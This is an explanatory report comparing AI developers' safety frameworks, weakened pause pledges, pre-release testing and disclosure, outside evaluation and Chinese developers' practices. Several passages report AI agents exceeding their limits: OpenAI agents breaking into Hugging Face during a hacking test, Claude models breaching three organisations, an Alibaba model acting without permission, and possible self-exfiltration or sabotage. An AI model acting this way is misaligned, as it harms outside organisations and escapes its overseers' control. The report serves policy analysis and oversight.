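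In late 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had a published framework with the main parts they had promised, which were capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Four of them had released open weights, and one is state-linked. Other frameworks lacked at least one part. Nvidia's, for example, had conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds, while Amazon's had thresholds and conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

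METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the quality of twelve frameworks, with much less favorable results. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. According to the study, many commitments are so vague that an outsider can't predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

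The thresholds also vary widely. The Future of Life Institute's summary shows that OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both companies have set a threshold, as they promised, but OpenAI's covers only much larger disasters.

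It is harder still to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute records how far each company has implemented its framework, relying largely on the company's own account. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) described xAI's framework as substantially implemented, citing the company's survey response. xAI did not answer the next survey, and in mid-2026 the institute described implementation as "in progress". Both assessments covered the same August 2025 version of the framework. The missing survey response seems a likelier explanation for the change than xAI having stopped doing things it had done before.

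### How four companies weakened their pledges to pause

The promise to stop is the part of the commitments most likely to cost a company money. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned it. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three elements in METR's comparison. The institute does not grade the other two, Microsoft and G42, so the lack of a similar finding about them may only mean that the reviewers never examined their pledges.

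Anthropic's change is the best documented. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic repeated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" in the changelog for the October 2024 version. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

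The practical difference is clearest for biological weapons. If a model could help a team of experts create a weapon far worse than past pandemics, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers. This would probably require security close to level four on the five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises only to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now and apply them to more kinds of use.

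Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when safety advocates would most want a developer to stop.

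Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped alone, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would spread to other companies and into law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying that "some parts of this theory of change have played out as we hoped".

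Some of the debate was about whether the old policy had ever promised a pause regardless of what competitors did. Commenters in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how to read earlier writing on such commitments, which also mentioned escape clauses. Anthropic itself acknowledges in version 3.0 that the previous policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not others did the same.

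Critics accept that the policy had good effects but think the change destroys its main value. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and lawmakers to adopt the idea. But he says the company has basically given up hard barriers to releasing a model and now relies on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. A Future of Life Institute reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

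The critics make a strong point about incentives, because a promise to stop only if others are safe too gives no company a reason to stop first. Several leading companies now have some version of that condition. But Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause would do little if the others didn't slow down. It also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

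Version 3.0 also adds some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and commission an outside review of its procedures roughly once a year. It also sets public safety goals, which it grades itself and does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. These measures give outsiders more information about what Anthropic is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

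OpenAI has retreated by making an exception to its rules on dangerous models, which otherwise still stand. Under the framework it revised in April 2025, which METR quotes, OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. But according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' models already create. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its competitors'. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

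Meta made the plainest commitment of all in its first framework, writing "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta replaced that framework in April 2026 with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and the Future of Life Institute's panel concluded that Meta had backtracked on pausing. According to the panel, under the new framework the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model, and the board has no power over deployment. The new framework also adds loss of control to the cyber, chemical and biological dangers that the old one covered.

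The evidence against Google DeepMind is weaker. A reviewer judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, but METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development in version 3.0, from September 2025. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version from April 2026, describes two main changes that make the rules stricter. The company now responds to some risks earlier and has raised its security standard against misuse. It deploys a model externally "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". This is still a condition for release, but it is vague about who decides and what risk is acceptable.

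xAI is the only company with a framework in the AI Safety Index that the panel does not accuse of such a retreat. It had less to retreat from, because METR found no conditions for halting development in its framework.

None of these changes automatically breaches the Seoul commitments, which allow signatories to revise their approach if they explain why. Anthropic explained its changes at length. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with unmanageable risks contains no exception for what competitors do. Reserving the right to go ahead because others have done so is hard to reconcile with that promise, at least if the model exceeds a threshold the company set itself. The company could avoid an open contradiction by raising the threshold.

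A company may still hold back models after weakening its pledge. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. The pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise, and it covers only general release, whereas the promise also covered training.

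### Two other voluntary schemes

If companies signed the Seoul commitments because they were generally willing to accept scrutiny, they should also take part in similar schemes. Two such schemes allow a rough check.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers have applied since August 2025. Developers who take part in the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which began in February 2025, answer a long questionnaire on topics including risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes every answer in full. The Future of Life Institute recorded where the nine companies it covers stood in mid-2026.

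| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | EU code | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Signed | Submitted |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Signed | Submitted |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Signed | Submitted |
| Meta | Signed | Published | Declined | None |
| xAI | Signed | Published | Safety and security chapter only | None |
| Mistral | Signed | None | Signed | None |
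| Z.ai | Signed | None | No public position | None |
| Alibaba | Not signed | None | No public position | None |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | No public position | None |

The three companies that lead the AI Safety Index did everything on the list. This result is partly circular, because taking part in these schemes counts towards a company's score on the index. The three Chinese companies did the least, but the Hiroshima framework comes from a group of countries that does not include China, so their absence from it means little.

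Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code but has published no framework and sent no Hiroshima report. The code's safety chapter calls for clear, measurable risk thresholds, which Mistral may have set in a private document. Meta refused to sign the code but has published a detailed framework. Mistral therefore ranks ahead of Meta by signatures but well behind it by published documents, which are the better measure because outsiders can check them.

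Both companies release open weights, so openness can't explain why they differ. The index does not grade G42 or TII.

### From promises to law

Some of the Seoul commitments are now compulsory in parts of the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in Illinois's SB 315.

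The three texts all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework is far higher.

The biggest change is that a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law in California, where before it risked only embarrassment. But companies still write their own frameworks, and the legal duty gives them a reason to promise less. The provisions that the institute quotes require a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but don't require it to stop at any particular level of danger.

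Anthropic already separates its voluntary promises from its legal requirements. Its voluntary policy covers the most extreme risks, such as threats to human existence, and contains the remaining promises to delay development. Anthropic can change this policy with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Separate documents cover the legal requirements. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, uses the figures of fifty deaths and $1 billion.

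The laws may do little about the signatories that never published anything. The duty in SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers, which probably leaves out small start-ups. A Californian regulator also has much less power over a government institute in Abu Dhabi than over a company in San Francisco.

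## Which developers test before release, and which publish the results?

A company can publish a safety framework without carrying out the tests it describes. The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment sheets compare the tests themselves. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published detailed tests for severe dangers in their flagship models. xAI had published fewer, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had published almost none.

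### What a serious test involves

Asking a public chatbot for a virus recipe is not a serious test of a dangerous capability, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion. A serious evaluation has six parts:

- A threat scenario, which specifies who might cause the harm, what skills and money they have, and which step they would need help with.
- A version of the model that does not refuse, which developers call "helpful-only". It reveals what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards.
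- Tools and repeated attempts, because an attacker would not give up after one bad answer.
- A human baseline, meaning the score that people get on the same tasks.
- A threshold, ideally a number that the developer fixes before the test.
- A decision about what happens if the model crosses the threshold, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a test result. If a model solves a task one time in five and each attempt is independent, it has a 59% chance of at least one success in four attempts and a 93% chance in twelve. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded on one of its protein tests, or any of twelve on its hacking challenges. This method makes sense if the attacker can recognise a success, as a hacker usually can, but someone with twelve different laboratory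 protocols may not know which one works.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for biological risk

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels for biology. Roughly, a model is High if it could help people with basic training create a known biological threat. It is Critical if it could help experts create a new one, or carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, its flagship when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence, included questions on all five stages of creating a biological threat.

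OpenAI tested several pre-release versions of the model. Outside researchers received versions that refused less often and had their content filters switched off. In some tasks, such as judging which proteins would bind to a given target, the model worked as an agent with a computer and a browser.

One of the tests, TroubleshootingBench, measures how well a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It has 156 questions, three on each of 52 protocols. Twelve scientists with doctorates took the same test, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, so a model that beats this score does better than about four in five of the experts. With only twelve people, though, the 80th-percentile score depends on the results of two or three of them.

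OpenAI had also set numerical thresholds in advance for the tests most relevant to the Critical level, which involve designing biological molecules or planning laboratory work without human help. GPT-5.5 stayed below them but beat the baseline on some tests of knowledge. OpenAI therefore treated it as High rather than Critical, which under its framework allows release with safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also tested the model's biological abilities. OpenAI then offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method of getting past the safeguards on all five biology questions it had set.

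Other companies ran similar tests and came to different conclusions. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test Claude Opus 4.7. They found it good at combining published research, but weak at new approaches and overconfident about what would work. Anthropic could not say confidently whether the model crossed its threshold for help with known weapons, so it applied the stronger protections anyway. Meta concluded that Muse Spark posed a high risk without safeguards and a moderate or lower risk with them.

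Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach even its lowest threshold for such weapons. It found the model accurate, but thought the model's instructions for critical stages were too incomplete to give much help to an attacker with low or moderate resources. The four companies define their thresholds differently, so we can't tell from their conclusions which model is the most dangerous.

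### What the most detailed reports leave out

An outsider can judge such a conclusion only if the developer explains the test. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists what developers should report, including which version of the model they tested, how they scored the answers, and what result would rule a danger in or out.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied this standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. None of the three companies gave a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified a result that would have proved its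 conclusion wrong.

These omissions can change how readers interpret the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Still, readers will worry more about expert-level scores than about a small improvement over the last Gemini.

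OpenAI's report on o3 used an easy format of a virology test, which hid the model's improvement over its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% on multiple-choice questions that asked for a single answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%.

Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports from spring 2025, which they chose partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model or had written too little to compare. The study therefore shows the weaknesses of the best reporting at the time, but not how many developers report their tests at all.

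Human baselines are also becoming less useful. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. A model that scores well below experts probably can't help an attacker much, but a score above theirs doesn't show that a beginner with the model would succeed in a real laboratory, where much depends on practical skill.

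A human uplift trial measures this more directly. Researchers give some people access to a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised uplift trial with novices in a physical laboratory, using models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic ran uplift trials with Claude Opus 4.6. However, the Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models in its index. The trials are slow, so companies that release a new model every few months will often have to rely on results for an older one.

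### What the nine companies published

In the table, "AI research" covers tests of whether a model could automate or greatly speed up AI development. "Misalignment" covers deception, sabotage and other behaviour the developer did not intend. All entries come from the Future of Life Institute except "partly" for xAI, which is a judgement based on the institute's evidence.

| Company and model | Risk areas with published tests | Method disclosed | External testers before release | Highest access given to testers | Bug bounty |
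|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Yes | UK AISI | Pre-release versions, with full reasoning visible | Private; up to $35,000 for defeating safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Yes | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | $25,000 top prize; biology only, April to June 2026 |
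| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Yes, mostly in the report on Gemini 3 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | Open to the public; up to $20,000 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Yes | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio and others | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Up to $30,000; privacy and security flaws only |
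| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biological and chemical, cyber, deception and manipulation | Partly | Not specified | Not specified | Security flaws only; model behaviour excluded |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | – | None found |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None commissioned | – | None found |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | – | None found |
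| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | – | None found |

Of the four companies at the bottom, all except Alibaba publish the weights of their flagship models.

Companies that publish detailed reports also have weaknesses in their testing. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one set of hacking challenges at the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledges that the newest models have nearly reached the limit of what this type of test can measure. To assess the model's ability to do AI research, Anthropic relied partly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who considered how employees were using the model. Google omitted two of the seven tasks in its main AI research test because they need internet access. Meta ran its most sensitive biological tests without outside tools and says the results may understate what the model can do.

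xAI's results did not lead to any stated decision. Grok 4.1 showed more deception and manipulation, but xAI had no formal threshold for either and did not assign the model a risk level. The Future of Life Institute also found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. xAI can therefore publish a worse result without having to change anything. It published no tests at all on AI research.

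The sheets are not completely reliable. According to Google's entry, the company described every change it made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, but Google admitted in its survey answer that the model's card left out some "very minor" changes. The same answer appears in OpenAI's column of the survey appendix, apparently by mistake, since OpenAI's entry in the sheet is that it released the version it had tested. Meta also receives praise in the summary for bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the sheet lists them as covering only privacy and security. Correcting these errors would change individual entries but wouldn't close the gap between Meta and the companies that published nothing.

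### Untested or unpublished?

"Not mentioned" means the Future of Life Institute's staff found no public evidence of a test, so the developer may still have run one. The grading scale does not account for unpublished tests, and defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled".

Z.ai, the only one of the four developers to answer the survey, said it had commissioned no external testing before release, which explains why it published nothing about such tests. The survey form listed an older model, GLM-4.6, but Z.ai was probably describing its latest, GLM-5, since OpenAI and Google answered the same outdated form about their newest models.

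Z.ai's internal testing is less clear. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version it had used in its final round of safety evaluations. It also described a safety team of more than ten technical staff who work on filters and on preventing users from getting around safeguards. The evaluations may have covered only whether GLM-5 refuses harmful requests.

Z.ai's technical report also gives GLM-5 a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software. Anthropic used the same test to assess its model's cyber risk, but Z.ai presented its score as an achievement, which shows that a developer can measure a dangerous ability without treating it as a danger.

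xAI is an example of the opposite problem, in which a company claims tests that it hasn't published. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI answered that it had commissioned external tests and completed them before broad internal use. It did not name the testers. xAI skipped the 2026 survey, and its entry became "not specified in the system card". If the earlier answer was true, a reader who relied on public documents would have wrongly concluded that no outsider had tested the model. But without the testers' names, nobody could check the answer.

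Mistral's silence is harder to excuse because it signed the EU's code of practice. The code requires signatories to evaluate models for severe risks. They must also use qualified outside evaluators unless they can't find any or the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed. Mistral may have run these evaluations privately, may believe the duty doesn't apply to its model, or may not have kept its promise. A regulator with access to its documents could find out which.

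Tests by outsiders after release, such as those Concordia AI runs on Chinese models, can't show whether a developer tested beforehand. That would require dated records of the tests or confirmation from a named tester. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify companies' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. An auditor with that access could distinguish a company that tested privately from one that didn't test, without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

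Disclosure laws also make it easier to interpret a developer's failure to publish test results. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part, by the time they release a new model. A company covered by the law that publishes nothing is breaking it, whether or not it ran the tests. But the law does not require outside testing, so a company could comply by reporting that there was none. The law had not yet taken effect when xAI published the Grok 4.1 card in November 2025.

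### How independent the outside tests are

The companies that publish the most still control much of the evidence about their own models. The Future of Life Institute found no independent review of internal safety evaluations at any of the nine companies. In such a review, an outsider would check the company's experiments, including whether it reported the results accurately, tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities and drew a reasonable conclusion. This differs from the external tests in the table, in which outsiders run their own experiments on a model.

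Illinois will require something close to this from 2028 under SB 315. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the auditor checks whether a company complied with the law's requirements for its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also cites a federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "independent evaluation".

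Most outside testers now work for a fee. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, although some decline, and it reports no financial ties with UK AISI, CAISI or METR. Google DeepMind also pays its testers, and both companies say payment never depends on the results. Paying is reasonable because skilled testing takes time and few testers could afford to work for free. Even so, a tester that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

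Testers also have limited time. No outside group had more than two to three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro before release. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5 because it lacked the capacity and had prioritized a longer project with OpenAI. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent tests in a standard called AEF-1, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites.

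Many teams at OpenAI had begun using GPT-5.5 before the company's external tests of the model were finished. Early internal use matters because a model can do harm without a public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a model with strong hacking abilities might succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research, if it also tended to try and could work independently for long enough. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents for such behaviour.

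According to the institute's summary, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use. But the institute's own survey table shows that Meta answered too, and that Meta's external tests finished before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify. OpenAI's answer makes it look worse than these two companies, but we don't know whether they did any better.

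Companies also influence what the public learns from outside tests. OpenAI requires testers to get approval before publishing pre-release results, and has the final say over its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries. Anthropic lets testers publish after it has reviewed their reports and possibly removed some material. In its survey response, OpenAI said that METR had published a report after such a review without changing the report's conclusions or tone. Companies have some good reasons for these restrictions. For example, a detailed report on a biological test could help an attacker.

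Protecting trade secrets is a more doubtful reason, and it became a public dispute in autumn 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that evaluators working inside the company could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic appeared to have softened its position by 8 October.

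Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, and said that it removes confidential information and allows evaluators to disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause could let a company withhold details that readers need to judge the risk.

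More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September provides for independent checks but gives no clear instructions on how to carry them out.

### Why counting incidents can reward companies that don't test

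Comparing companies by incident counts instead of their safety documents could be misleading. The Future of Life Institute's incident indicator covers only publicly reported incidents, and companies that test their models thoroughly are likely to have more of them to report.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its models during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Both companies let a test harm outsiders, which is a serious failure. But a company that never tests whether its agents can hack will have no accidents of this kind, and may learn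 what its model can do only after customers have it.

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many tests a developer runs, how often a test goes wrong, and how often the developer notices and reports it. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 tests with agents, 1% of them cause an incident, and it reports nine out of ten. The public would hear of nine incidents on average. Suppose another developer runs 50 tests, 4% of them cause an incident, and it reports one in four. The public would hear of half an incident on average. The second developer's tests are four times as likely to go wrong, but it has an eighteenth as many reported incidents.

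A fairer comparison would divide incidents by the number of tests or hours of use, but developers rarely publish those figures. How an incident became known is easier to establish. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring therefore failed to catch the attack in time, though the company later published a detailed account. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins itself.

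Even a detailed account may reflect the company's interests. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed.

The institute's panel considers how companies respond to incidents. Reviewers marked Alibaba down because one of its models had acted as an agent without permission, but they credited the company with handling the problem properly and praised its openness about its models' misaligned behaviour. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure came too late to affect the Summer 2026 grades.

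## What do Concordia AI's reports show about Chinese developers?

All three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index failed its risk assessment domain, mainly because they had published little about their tests. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, follows Chinese developers more closely than the Index does and tests their models itself. In its first round of results, only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted misuse consistently, but the other differences between models did not split clearly between Chinese and American developers.

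Concordia publishes a newsletter, an annual report and an online platform that monitors the risks of models from around the world. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that people working in AI in China think less about when machines will match human abilities and more about building practical applications. If he is right, Chinese developers may also see less reason to test for catastrophic risks.

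The annual report covers research and policy as well as companies. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months, a large share of them from 11 research groups. Growth in this research doesn't show whether companies test their own products. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

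Money limits what groups like Concordia can do. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", because strict rules on charities make it hard for wealthy donors to fund it. The government therefore leads, and some organisations sell safety services to companies. This doesn't show who funds Concordia. If it depended on developers or officials, it would have a reason to be tactful about them. Concordia has also worked on risk management with Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose models it might have to judge. However, its newsletter has pointed out gaps in testing by a state-backed institution.

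### What Chinese developers publish about their tests

The most detailed count of published tests comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, which examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of these results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

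A result counted only if it was a number or a substantive conclusion about, for example, harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. Arab48 explains that SemiAnalysis didn't accept general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety, or apply a flagship model's results to other versions. If a company published thorough tests of its largest model and released nine smaller versions without separate results, only one of the ten releases would count, even though the company had tested the most dangerous one. The figure also includes models from 2021, when safety reports were rare everywhere.

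For these reasons, the 3.6% probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank them and gave no comparable figure for American companies. Its other main finding, which doesn't have this problem, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published such tests for their flagships by June.

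Chinese companies disclose some problems in their technical papers. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes papers in which AI agents exploited network access that their test environments allowed, or crashed the developer's internal systems. None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside organisation. Colville also found that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies.

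DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and is developing internal systems for managing risk. Readers can't connect these practices to a particular model. But DeepSeek has also published unflattering figures showing that attackers got past one model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*.

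Even less is public about who does this work. Concordia's newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had created a safety department, and Z.ai has described its own safety team, but neither account shows whether safety staff can delay a release.

### How Concordia measures risk

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform depends much less on what companies choose to publish, because Concordia runs the tests itself. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered four kinds of risk in models from 15 developers across several countries: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control.

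Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests measure what the model knows or can do, such as finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Safety tests measure how often it refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting around its safeguards), and how honest it is. Concordia combines the two scores in a risk index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

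A model's index can therefore rise even if its safeguards stay the same. This happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. According to Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, they were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Reasoning models also made up most of Concordia's "risk Pareto frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

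In the year before the first report, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track only the riskiest model so far in each area, so they can't fall when developers release safer models and are a poor guide to the typical developer. The trends for individual model families are more useful for comparing countries.

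| Model family | Developer | Country | Change in risk index over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | United States | Stayed low in all four areas |
| Claude | Anthropic | United States | Stayed low in all four areas |
| Grok | xAI | United States | Rose sharply for loss of control |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China | Early rise, then a fall for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Qwen | Alibaba | China | Early rise, then a fall for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
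| MiniMax | MiniMax | China | Early rise, then a fall for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | China | Rose steeply for biological risks |

The two steadiest model families came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American. But Grok, also American, was less steady, and three of the four Chinese families improved after a bad start. It therefore makes more sense to single out OpenAI and Anthropic than American developers as a group.

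Most developers had weak safeguards. On a test using 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, but only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. The tests covered models from around the world, so the poor results were not specific to Chinese developers.

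Concordia also found that the most capable models were mostly closed, but that open-weight and closed models had similar capability and safety scores overall. In biology, however, open-weight models scored notably lower. It is unclear whether they scored lower on capability, safety or both, which matters because lower capability would reduce the risk from these models while lower safety would increase it.

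### What changed in 2026

Concordia AI's first-quarter 2026 report, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can collect harmful requests and teach a model to decline them, but it is harder to produce examples that make a model honest in situations nobody has thought of.

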